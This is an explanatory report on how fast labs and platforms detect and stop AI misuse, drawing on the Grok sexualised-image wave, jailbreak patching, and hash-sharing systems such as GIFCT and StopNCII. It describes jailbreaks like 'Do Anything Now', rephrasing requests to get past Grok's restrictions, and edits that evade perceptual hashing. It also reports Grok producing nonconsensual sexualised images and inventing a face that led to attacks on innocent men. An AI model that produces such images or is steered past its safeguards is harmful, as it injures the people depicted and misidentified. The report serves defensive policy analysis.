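# Response latency in AI misuse: how quickly labs and platforms detect and stop it, and how quickly they would need to

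## What is response latency, and why would it matter for safety?

Response latency in AI misuse is the time from the start of a misuse until a measure stops it. The term covers deliberate misuse by people, such as using a model to make fake nude pictures, write malware or run a fraud, but not models acting against their instructions. Much AI safety research is about how to keep safeguards from failing. Response latency matters once a safeguard has failed, because the harm then depends partly on how long the misuse continues before someone notices and stops it.

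In one case from January 2026, harm followed AI misuse within a day. On January 7, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, to remove the mask seen in bystanders' videos, and Grok invented a face. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the picture was circulating late that same day, along with the name Steve Grove. By the next morning, strangers were attacking at least two men of that name, neither of whom had any link to the shooting. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, then removed the personal account of one of them, a gun shop owner in Missouri, and quickly rejected his appeal. A correction on the afternoon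 of January 8 would have come too late for him, and Meta's fast decision penalized the wrong person.

### Basic terms

The unmasking requests were a small misuse wave, meaning a rapid rise in one kind of misuse as many people copy a method or a file. A much larger wave was happening on X in the same days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to its image editing on December 31, 2025, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. It conservatively estimates that at least 41 percent of those 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

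Grok simply carried out these requests. Misusing a better-guarded model usually requires a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, gives "Do Anything Now" as an early example. Users of the first ChatGPT could add this block of text to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. A jailbreak is called universal if it works for most harmful requests in a domain, and narrow if it works for only one or a few.

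Labs defend against jailbreaks partly with safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a model's inputs or outputs and block the harmful ones. A false positive is a harmless request that a classifier blocks by mistake. Platforms that host files can also use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. A hash lets another platform recognise a copy of a file without receiving the file itself. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits an image. Both kinds of hash can speed up the removal of copies, but only after someone has identified the original by other means.

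In a staged release, the developer gives a model, or some of its abilities, to a few users first and to more users later. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download, so its developer cannot patch or withdraw downloaded copies.

### The successive clocks

Between the first misuse and a working remedy several clocks run one after another, and different people control them.

| Clock | What stops it | Who mostly controls it |
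|---|---|---|
| First misuse to detection | The responsible company learns of the misuse | The company's monitoring staff, or an outside reporter such as a victim, journalist or researcher |
| Detection to decision | The company confirms the problem and chooses a measure | The lab or platform, sometimes under government pressure |
| Decision to fix built | Engineers have a patch, filter or restriction that works | The lab or platform |
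| Fix built to fix in force | The measure applies to all users | The lab or platform, plus any firm that runs the model in its own product |
| Fix in force to copies removed | Platforms take down what is still circulating | Platforms, helped by reporters and shared hashes |

The first row is detection time. The next three make up remediation time, the part of response latency from learning of the misuse to having a working fix in place. Response latency ends there, but the harm may continue, since material people made earlier keeps circulating. The last row covers the time until that circulation stops.

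The company whose tool made the material and the platform that spreads it may have separate response times. In January 2024, AI-generated nude images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. According to PopSci's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, X took 17 hours to remove one post, which had reportedly drawn 45 million views by then. People had been making sexual images of celebrities with Designer, a Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported the week after the Swift images went viral that Microsoft added protections only after journalists had traced them to groups that used the tool. Microsoft's change was aimed at new images, which X's takedown did not prevent, but it did not remove any existing posts.

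Confirmation can be slow even when a report arrives promptly, because the parties may disagree about what it shows. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The government described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department then issued an export control directive, which led Anthropic to cut off public access to the model. So a government can force a lab to act before the parties agree on how severe the problem is.

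A company can build a fix quickly if it accepts a crude one. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for incidents with deployed models, takes its stages from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. The measures it lists range from blocking individual users, through limiting the number of prompts and filtering outputs, to full shutdown. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly prompt limit and learns from journalists that people are using the model to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except vetted customers in safety-critical work. It then takes several months to track down the culprits and prepare a lasting remedy. Any reported response time therefore depends heavily on which of these steps counts as the fix. The framework also places much of the work before the incident, since a company that has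 already decided who may order a shutdown, and under what conditions, does not have to argue about it while the misuse continues.

Published figures often cover only one part of this sequence. Platforms typically report the time from notice to action, and for illegal content the median in 2024 was below 24 hours. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead measured the time from posting to removal in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, using a European Union database in which platforms record both dates. Their fitted averages for 2024 were 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube.

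The comparison is limited because copyright cases make up over 90 percent of the YouTube records, and the sample holds only removals that platforms labelled as illegal content, a tiny share of everything they moderate. But copyright cannot explain TikTok's average of 6 days for intimate images posted without consent. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay falls before anyone detects or flags the content. They cannot show this directly because the database has no field for the date of detection, and they ask regulators to require one. Similarly, a lab that says it patched a jailbreak within a day of receiving a report has given only its remediation time, and people may have used the jailbreak for weeks before the report.

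### How harm grows with delay

The simplest model assumes that a misuse produces harmful items at a steady rate, so harm equals rate times latency. If a fraudster sends 100 scam messages an hour, a company that takes twelve hours to stop them allows 1,200 messages. Halving the latency to six hours halves the harm to 600. The model fits a lone misuser or a group that keeps its method secret.

In a misuse wave the rate itself grows. Suppose it starts at r items an hour and doubles every d hours, so that after t hours it stands at r·2^(t/d). Adding up that rate from the start until hour T gives

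total = (r·d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With r = 100 an hour and d = 2 hours, the total is about 2,020 items after 6 hours and about 18,180 after 12. Twice the latency brings nine times the harm, and just over half of those 18,180 items appear in the final two hours. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real incident.

The formula also allows a rough comparison of remedies. Halving the starting rate cuts the 12-hour total to about 9,100, while acting two hours sooner cuts the total to about 8,900. Slowing the spread so that the rate doubles every four hours instead of every two cuts the 12-hour total to about 4,040.

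No wave doubles for long, though, because interest fades or the audience runs out, and after that a response prevents very little. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) followed the Facebook posts of 2,551 US news sources around the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts collected 90 percent of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In the ordinary weeks before the riot, removed posts disappeared after a median of 21 hours, which prevented only about 21 percent of their predicted total engagement. (The data do not distinguish posts that Facebook removed from posts that the news sources deleted themselves.) Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts as well, and those removals prevented less than 1 percent of predicted engagement.

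How much a delay matters also depends on how contagious the material is. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) treats a harmful post like an infection that directly causes n* further harmful posts on average. If n* is below 1, the whole cascade averages 1/(1 − n*) posts, including the original. Removing posts after a delay lowers n* to the average number of further posts each one directly caused before removal.

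A post with n* = 0.75 would start a cascade that reaches 4 posts. If a platform removes the post and each harmful descendant at its half-life, when it has produced half its direct offspring, the cascade shrinks to 1.6 posts, a cut of 60 percent. For a post with n* = 0.44, the cut is only 28 percent. Removal does the most good against the most contagious material, because each post taken down would have had more descendants. A single target time for all platforms makes little sense, because half-lives differ enormously between them. A 2023 survey that Schneider and Rizoiu use puts them at 24 minutes on Twitter (now X), 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube.

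Estimates of the effect of removing posts after about a day vary a good deal. Schneider and Rizoiu calculate that it reduces harm by 29 percent for Twitter discussions under one climate-sceptic hashtag and by 13 percent under a nationalist one. In a simulated network, Truong and colleagues find that removal within a day on average cuts both views and the number of people reached by about 60 percent, and that average delays below nine hours cut them by 95 percent or more. Part of the gap is probably because the simulation's delay is an average, so many posts disappear within the first few hours, whereas Schneider and Rizoiu let every post stand for the full 24. None of this work deals with AI output specifically, but it suggests that on fast public platforms the useful response time is a matter of hours, and that shortening a delay from three weeks to two would change almost nothing.

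### When speed matters little

A fast response helps little when the first misuse already does the damage. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues for quickly patching jailbreaks as an alternative to searching for unbreakable defences, but concedes that this may not be enough where a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. Peng and colleagues ask whether a misuser needs many exchanges with the jailbroken model or only a handful. A scam operation needs thousands of messages, so a patch on the second day spares most of the victims, but a single answer might supply the missing step in a recipe for a weapon. In the model above, all the harm then occurs at hour zero, and no value of T reduces it. Peng and colleagues also suggest that people may try a new jailbreak on mild requests before anyone uses it for dangerous ones, which would give the lab some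 warning.

Speed also matters little when nobody can recall the material or the model. A platform can delete a post but not the copies on people's phones, although a quick response still prevents new images. With open-weight models, a quick response can't do even that. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on such models, notes that nobody can contain them after release and that others can retrain them to bypass the built-in safeguards. The maker may therefore detect misuse within minutes and still have no way to stop it.

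### Prevention and response

Prevention blocks misuse in advance, by training a model to refuse or running a classifier during the conversation. Response begins after misuse has got past these safeguards. A lab with perfect prevention would need no response, but Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make its models perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It says it therefore combines safeguards that make jailbreaks narrow or expensive with monitoring to quickly detect and shut down those that succeed.

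The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Safeguards can also become outdated quickly. In January 2026, as CNAS recounts, Anthropic's defences withstood every attempt at a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing. In February the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a stronger method of attack, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A safeguard that works on the day of release may not work two months later, and developers then have to rely on their ability to respond to misuse.

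Response depends on prevention just as much, because it does nothing for the first victims and fails under both of the conditions above. Prevention that is good but imperfect also gives responders more time. Misuse starts at a lower rate if a jailbreak is narrow, and the rate doubles more slowly if the jailbreak takes skill to reproduce. Slower doubling had the largest effect in the worked example. CNAS calls how easily others can reproduce a jailbreak "diffusion" and makes it one of four axes for judging severity. The axis ranges from methods that only a single sophisticated team can use to prompts that anyone can copy from a public page.

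Cautious classifiers and fast responses to reports both increase false positives. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Moderators with less time to check each report will more often remove harmless posts. Truong and colleagues propose that platforms immediately remove only the obvious cases and reduce the visibility of other posts while reviewing them. This slows a post's spread before reviewers have confirmed a violation.

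## How do platforms share fingerprints of harmful files, and how quickly?

Hash sharing saves platforms from each having to find and review the same harmful file. When one company identifies such a file, it adds the file's fingerprint, or hash, to a shared database, and other companies check new uploads against that database. This can let the other companies detect the file at upload rather than days later.

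### From a file to a fingerprint

An exact hash treats a file as one long number and scrambles it into a short one. MD5 and SHA-256 are common algorithms for this. Identical files always give the same hash, and two different files practically never do so by accident. The algorithms are designed to be sensitive to small changes, so changing a single pixel flips about half the bits of the hash. Saving a picture again at lower quality is therefore enough to prevent a match, and messaging apps that compress pictures do this unintentionally.

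A perceptual hash instead encodes what a picture looks like. Facebook published one called PDQ in 2019 for other companies to use for free. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then describes the small picture as a sum of light-and-dark wave patterns and keeps 256 of the broadest ones. For each pattern, it writes a 1 if the strength is above the median of the 256 and a 0 otherwise. Resizing or recompressing a picture hardly affects the broad patterns, so only a few of the hash's 256 bits change.

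To compare two pictures, a computer lines up their fingerprints and counts the positions where they differ. Computer scientists call this count the Hamming distance. If it is no higher than a chosen threshold, the system reports a match. Here is an invented example with 16 bits instead of 256:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful original | 1011 0010 1110 0100 | 0 |
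| Recompressed copy | 1011 0110 1100 0100 | 2 |
| Cropped copy with a caption | 1001 0110 1010 0101 | 4 |
| Copy filmed off a screen | 0011 0110 1010 1001 | 6 |
| Harmless holiday photo | 0011 1010 0111 0010 | 6 |

A threshold of 2 catches only the recompressed copy, and a threshold of 4 adds the cropped one. Catching the copy filmed off a screen requires a threshold of 6, which also flags the holiday photo. Chance matches become more common as the threshold rises. If an unrelated picture's 16 bits were coin flips, the chance of it falling within 2, 4 or 6 bits of the original would be about 0.2, 3.8 or 23 percent, respectively.

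Unrelated 256-bit fingerprints are very unlikely to match by chance. They differ in about 128 bits on average, and PDQ's documentation suggests accepting a match when two fingerprints differ in 31 or fewer. The innocent files that still match tend to share a coarse layout with a harmful file, such as two memes made from the same template or two screenshots of text on a white page. Even rare errors add up on a large platform. A company that checked a billion images a day and wrongly matched one in a million would get 1,000 false positives a day. If only 100 real copies arrived each day, ten out of every eleven matches would be wrong.

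Video systems take fingerprints of many frames and compare the sequences. For both pictures and videos, a match shows only that two files look alike. A news programme that broadcasts part of an attacker's video can produce the same match as a supporter who uploads it, so someone still has to check the context.

### Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. Facebook said over the following days that the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and that no viewer reported it while it was running. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police. By then, the original had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted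 a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. Matching therefore stopped roughly 80 percent before any user could see them, and up to 300,000 got through. Facebook did not say how many people watched those, which would be the most useful figure for judging the harm. Many of the copies that got through had been edited or filmed off a screen, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began matching the soundtrack, since editing the picture often leaves the sound unchanged.

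Seven months later, a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed for about 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. Twitch reported that about five people watched live and about 2,200 watched the automatic recording in the half hour before Twitch removed it.

By 2022 the first step had become much faster. On May 14 of that year, a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, again while streaming on Twitch. Twitch cut off the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began. Only 22 people were watching, but at least one of them saved a recording. The Washington Post reported that a copy on Streamable, a small video-hosting site, drew more than three million views before Streamable removed it. The Post also reported that Facebook left up a post linking to that copy for more than ten hours.

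Between Christchurch and Buffalo, the time to the first removal fell from around half an hour to about two minutes, but a single copy of the Buffalo video had hundreds of times as many views as the Christchurch original. This is close to the case in which speed matters little, because one viewer with a screen recorder was enough to start the spread of copies. A faster response to the copies could still have helped, but the companies had a gap in detecting them. Facebook can hash a video that someone uploads to Facebook, but a link to Streamable contains no video to hash. Streamable joined the platforms' consortium only in 2024, according to GIFCT.

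People continue to upload such videos for years. By the end of 2025 the consortium's database held 90,772 hashes with the Christchurch label and 46,280 with the Buffalo label. Whether an attack was livestreamed is a poor guide to how many copies will follow. The largest group, with 119,764 hashes, came from a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, where the attackers streamed nothing and released a recorded video afterwards. A bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which the attacker did stream, accounts for just three.

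### GIFCT and its database

The consortium is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes how the sharing works. A member finds terrorist or violent extremist material on its own service, computes a hash and checks that the material fits GIFCT's list of qualifying content types. The member then adds the hash to the database without any user data. When someone uploads a file to a second member's platform, that company's software hashes the file and compares the result with the database. The software flags any match for a human reviewer, who applies the second company's own rules, so adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another member's platform.

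The taxonomy at first covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019 and, after a review in 2021, manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2025, about 92 percent of hashes carried a label for a type of behaviour. Three quarters of these labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, which reviewers need more judgement to identify than a known execution video.

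At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, about 123,500 more than a year before. GIFCT reported that they represented about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, the same number it reported for 2024. Most of the year's additions were therefore probably new versions of known material, unless members deleted old items about as fast as they added new ones.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and GIFCT (2026) counted 44 that November. Seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. X, a founder when it was Twitter, left that year to concentrate on its internal safety work. Members do not necessarily check uploads against the database. GIFCT names 23 services that have connected to the database or are connecting, and the list does not include Streamable, TikTok, Snap, Roblox or Anthropic.

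### How quickly GIFCT activates its protocols

GIFCT created its incident protocols after the Christchurch attack, which it now classes as the prototype. It first activated the Content Incident Protocol for the Halle attack. The protocol let members share hashes of an attacker's livestream under a label for that attack. GIFCT used a related protocol, the Content Incident, for the recorded videos from Udaipur and from a hostage-taking in Volgograd, Russia.

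In September 2025 GIFCT retired both and launched a revised Incident Response Framework with three types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers attacks in which the attacker or an accomplice produced images or video, and it is the only type that opens hash sharing. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attacks in which the attacker had a significant online presence but made no media during the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events that have no obvious end or whose facts are still unclear.

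In 2025, GIFCT and its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents and activated the framework for 14 of them. Eight of the 14 have the new labels. They opened hash sharing for only two of the 14: a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May (under the old protocol) and one in the Moscow region in December (under the new protocol).

The pace of activations then rose sharply. GIFCT's public list, *Incident Response Activity*, shows 28 activations in 2026 up to November 10, ten of them Perpetrator Content Incidents. A rise in attacks is probably part of the reason. ISD, a research institute on extremism, describes a surge of school attacks across 15 countries in the autumn of 2026 in *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis*, and links the surge to online communities that glorify killers.

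GIFCT publishes a notice for each Perpetrator Content Incident, stating when it was activated and concluded. The table uses GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) for Schongau, Germany, and the corresponding notices for Zagreb, Banga, Rome and Kuching. Times are in US Eastern Time.

| Place of attack | Activated | Public notice after | Concluded after | Distinct items hashed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
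| Schongau, Germany | July 8, 3:22 p.m. | 8 minutes | 23 hours 6 minutes | 4 |
| Zagreb, Croatia | September 14, 2:04 p.m. | 36 minutes | 22 hours 42 minutes | 3 |
| Banga, Philippines | September 18, 3:00 p.m. | 30 minutes | 71 hours 32 minutes | 3 |
| Rome, Italy | September 21, 3:11 p.m. | 19 minutes | 23 hours 8 minutes | 42 |
| Kuching, Malaysia | October 21, 8:46 a.m. | 29 minutes | 31 hours 8 minutes | 826 |

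The number of items varies far more than the times. During the Kuching activation, members hashed distinct items for 31 hours and reached about the number of versions Facebook had found of the Christchurch video. During the Banga activation, they hashed three items over three days. GIFCT decides when to end an activation based on how long ago the violence ended and on members' reports of attempts to upload new versions, so an activation's length does not measure how long the copies circulated. Members can add hashes after it ends.

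The notices omit the delay that matters most here, the time from the attack, or from the first upload, to the activation. Other sources make it possible to estimate this delay for a few attacks. In Pirkkala, the police received an alert shortly before 11 a.m. local time. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025) puts the activation at 10:13 a.m. US Eastern time, a little over six hours later.

The delay seems to have been much longer in Zagreb. GIFCT does not identify the attack behind that notice, but it was most likely a stabbing at a high school. Associated Press' *High school stabbing in Croatia leaves 2 wounded and attacker detained* (2026) dates the stabbing to Friday, September 11. A teacher quoted in *Rekao mi je da je došao da ubije nekoga i sebe* (2026), a report from the Serbian newspaper Kurir, arrived at 7:55 that morning and saw pupils running out of the building. GIFCT activated its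 protocol the following Monday, about 84 hours later. Based on Goldstein and colleagues' figures, a typical Facebook post would have received nearly all its engagement by then.

The delays for San Diego and Montreal may fall in between. GIFCT's list dates the incidents to May 18 and June 22, 2026, but its notices give the following day for each activation. If the listed dates are those of the attacks, activation came at least eight hours after the attack in San Diego and at least five and a half hours after the one in Montreal.

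GIFCT's procedure may be one reason for these delays. Its Operating Board has to make a formal decision before a Perpetrator Content Incident can begin, and staff then review the material and inform members and governments. The 84 hours in Zagreb also included a weekend, but GIFCT sometimes acts outside office hours. It activated the Montreal incident at 5:38 in the morning and concluded the one in Trescore Balneario, Italy, on a Saturday evening. Alternatively, the attacker's video may have appeared only days after the stabbing, in which case GIFCT could have acted within minutes of seeing it. The published times don't show which explanation is correct.

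GIFCT would reply that the response starts before activation. In its notices, it states that it was already exchanging information with members before each activation, and that individual platforms were enforcing their own rules at the same time. Members can also hash a violent video under one of the behavioural labels without an activation. So 84 hours is an upper limit on one formal step, and the delay on a given platform may have been much shorter. Outsiders can't check, because the notices give the number of items members hashed, but not how many copies they removed or how long those copies had been online.

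### Databases for child abuse material and intimate images

Two older systems deal with child sexual abuse material. American companies that find such material must by law report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also distributes lists of hashes to companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain employs analysts who find and grade the material themselves. By 2024 NCMEC's lists held several million hashes and the IWF's more than two million, and the IWF had around 200 member companies. A shared database of this material is simpler to run than one for terrorism because the material is illegal almost everywhere, so reviewers seldom need to check whether a copy is part of a news report.

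StopNCII deals with intimate images of adults that someone shares, or threatens to share, without consent. The British charity SWGfL launched it with Meta in December 2021. A person who fears exposure selects the pictures on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hashes and sends only those. Participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Microsoft's search engine Bing, then look for matches and review them under their own rules. NCMEC runs a similar service called Take It Down for people who were under 18 in the pictures.

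StopNCII can be faster than the other databases because the victim already has the file. In a blackmail case, the hash can be in the database before the picture is first uploaded, so a participating platform can block the picture before anyone there sees it. GIFCT can't do this for an attack video, which doesn't exist until the attack. But since StopNCII never receives the picture, its staff can't check that a submitted hash belongs to an intimate image. Someone could submit the hash of an embarrassing news photo. Platforms have to catch such submissions when they review matches, which takes time.

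Lantern, which the industry group Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, covers accounts as well as files. Its members exchange signals about accounts that break rules against child sexual exploitation, such as email addresses, usernames, web addresses and the keywords that offenders use for grooming. An offender may approach a child in a game and then move the conversation to a messaging app, so each company sees only part of the contact. During the pilot, the file-hosting company MEGA shared web addresses that it had taken down for abuse material, and Meta used them to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts. Lantern began with eight companies and had 26 by the end of 2024.

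### What shared fingerprints miss

The databases have no effect on sites outside the membership. *Gore and Violent Extremism* (Fisher and Bradley, 2025) examines websites that collect footage of real deaths. The sites are free to visit, have no safety features for users or children, and hold thousands of videos of terrorist violence. Most have buttons for downloading a video or sharing it to social media. A GIFCT member can block the file when someone uploads it again, but the source stays open, and a shared link raises the same difficulty as the Streamable copy did in 2022. GIFCT has responded by recruiting more companies and setting up a working group for 2026 to explore ways of sharing web addresses and analysing audio. X's departure shows the weakness of a voluntary system, since a large platform can leave whenever it prefers to work alone.

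Edited files are a problem even among member platforms. Most people who edit a video do so crudely, and a looser matching threshold catches many of them, but a determined person can do better. Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested small, targeted changes that leave a picture looking much the same to a person. More than 99.9 percent of the altered pictures escaped perceptual hashing. They estimated that a threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag more than a billion images a day on a large messaging service. The attack matters a good deal for small groups of committed abusers, but less for a wave of AI misuse, because most people who pass on a fake picture make no effort to disguise it.

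A wrong entry in a shared database can spread to every member that uses it. The clearest example comes from a database used by only one company, Meta. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to Meta's internal bank of forbidden images, and the system then removed copies wherever people posted them. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case, on which it ruled in 2022. If many companies shared the database, winning an appeal on one platform would not restore the post on the others.

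GIFCT defends its system by saying that nothing in it happens automatically and that each member reviews matches for itself. Members can also comment on hashes and withdraw their own, but at the end of 2025 only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback. GIFCT notes that the vast majority of this feedback agreed with the labels, but the other hashes have no recorded second opinion. Reviewing each match also slows the response. Facebook could block 1.2 million Christchurch videos at upload only because it did not wait for a person to look at each one. When harmful files are spreading fast, a platform has to either act on matches at once and accept the database's errors, or hold files until a reviewer is free.

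Outsiders can do little to find out how often the databases are wrong. They can't inspect the files behind GIFCT's hashes, and for child abuse material it would be a crime to try. GIFCT's figures for activations in 2024 are also inconsistent. The summary of its report for that year gives seven, the board chair's letter refers to formal responses to four events, and its public list shows five. NCMEC, however, hired the contractor Concentrix to check more than half a million files on its list, and announced in 2024 that 99.99 percent of them were correctly there. That is strong evidence that careful vetting works for material with a fairly clear legal definition, but weaker evidence for a category like the glorification of terrorism, on which honest reviewers will disagree.

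A hash can only match a file that someone has already seen, and this is the limit most directly relevant to AI. *The Virtual Recreation of Extremist Violence on TikTok* (2026), by GPAHE, an American group that monitors extremism, gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Users of the virtual reality game BONELAB re-enact white supremacist attacks, with the original weapons, locations and symbols, and post the recordings on TikTok. GPAHE found that TikTok continued to host them. TikTok belongs to GIFCT, but each recording is a new file, so the hash of the real attack video does not match it.

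An image generator produces new files with every request. The sexualised pictures that Grok made in January 2026 had no earlier hash, so matching could have caught only later copies of them. Checking what users upload to a generator would not have helped much either, because a fake nude usually starts from an ordinary photo of a clothed person, which no database lists as harmful. StopNCII can block a fake once the victim has found and submitted it, but a user can make another version in seconds, and the victim then has to find that one too. Lantern's sharing of signals about accounts is more promising, because a person who makes hundreds of different fakes may do so from the same account, though a company still has to notice that account first.

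## How long did it take to stop Grok's undressing images?

Since shared fingerprints can't catch new pictures, only X and xAI could stop the Grok images at the source. X blocked the most visible kind on January 14, 2026, three weeks after Musk announced the image-editing feature and twelve days after India's government demanded action. This was a partial fix. It applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and app, and people soon found ways around it even on X. There is no date for the end of the misuse.

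### From the new feature to the block

People had been asking Grok to undress women in photos since at least May 2025. *Live Coverage*, a running timeline (Harrison Dupré, 2026), places the start of the larger wave in late December. Between December 20 and 22, a growing number of users found that Grok would make a picture of a scantily clad woman and then turn the clothes transparent on request. On December 24, Musk announced that X users could now have Grok edit images and videos, including other people's, without the original poster's permission or knowledge. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to December 29 instead, perhaps because X took a few days to roll it out.

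The undressing trend grew quickly between December 28 and 31. Users often began by telling Grok to put a woman in "a tiny bikini", then made more explicit requests as the thread went on. Grok posted the images publicly. On December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. By then the Indian press was already reporting on the undressing of actresses and ordinary users. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

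Musk first reacted on January 2, posting laughing emojis about an image of a toaster that Grok had dressed in a bikini. The next day he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it, but he announced no change to the tool.

On January 9, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. (The New York Times gives January 8, possibly because of time zones.) But the restriction only stopped free users who asked Grok in a public reply, according to TechSpot (2026). They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the app. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for free, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that day, and subscribers could generate and edit images as before.

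On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. In countries where such pictures are illegal, X said it would also block Grok from generating them anywhere on the platform. Reporters tested this the next day. Matthews (2026) reports that free users could still alter a picture by clicking the edit button beside it. In Britain, where the stricter rule applied, staff at The Verge could still undress images of real women, often just by rephrasing the request. A researcher told Wired that Grok.com still produced photorealistic nudity and put people from uploaded photos in bikinis.

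A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account was largely ignoring requests for bikinis, although it still generated images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The measure therefore worked fairly well for public replies, which had made the wave so visible, but it did not affect images that people made privately on the website or app.

### What the counts measured

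Several groups counted Grok's images, but each counted something different, so their figures are easy to confuse. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a day of posts from the Grok account, and *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) gives her main results. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, covered longer periods. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's figures. The earliest large sample is in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, published on January 5, 2026.

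| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | Analysis of 20,000 Grok images | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | Analysis of images the Grok account posted to X | About 6,700 an hour, 85% of images |
| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | All images, including harmless ones | Post records from the analytics company Tweet Binder | 4.4 million |
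| The New York Times | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, and reviewers checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | AI-assisted analysis of a random 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million |

Much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million exists because the two groups counted different things. The Times counted only images of women and aimed for a conservative figure. CCDH included everyone and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, whether or not that person had consented. Its total therefore includes an unknown number of photos that people edited of themselves.

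CCDH's figure for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from generated pictures adds unmeasured error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The estimate doesn't support that wording, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and some of the images CCDH counted may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

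Oh also compared Grok with the top five other websites for sexualised deepfakes, which averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Nolan doesn't make clear whether this is the average for each site or for all five together, but heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure. Grok produced about 17 times as many images as the five sites together if the figure is per site, and about 85 times as many if it is combined.

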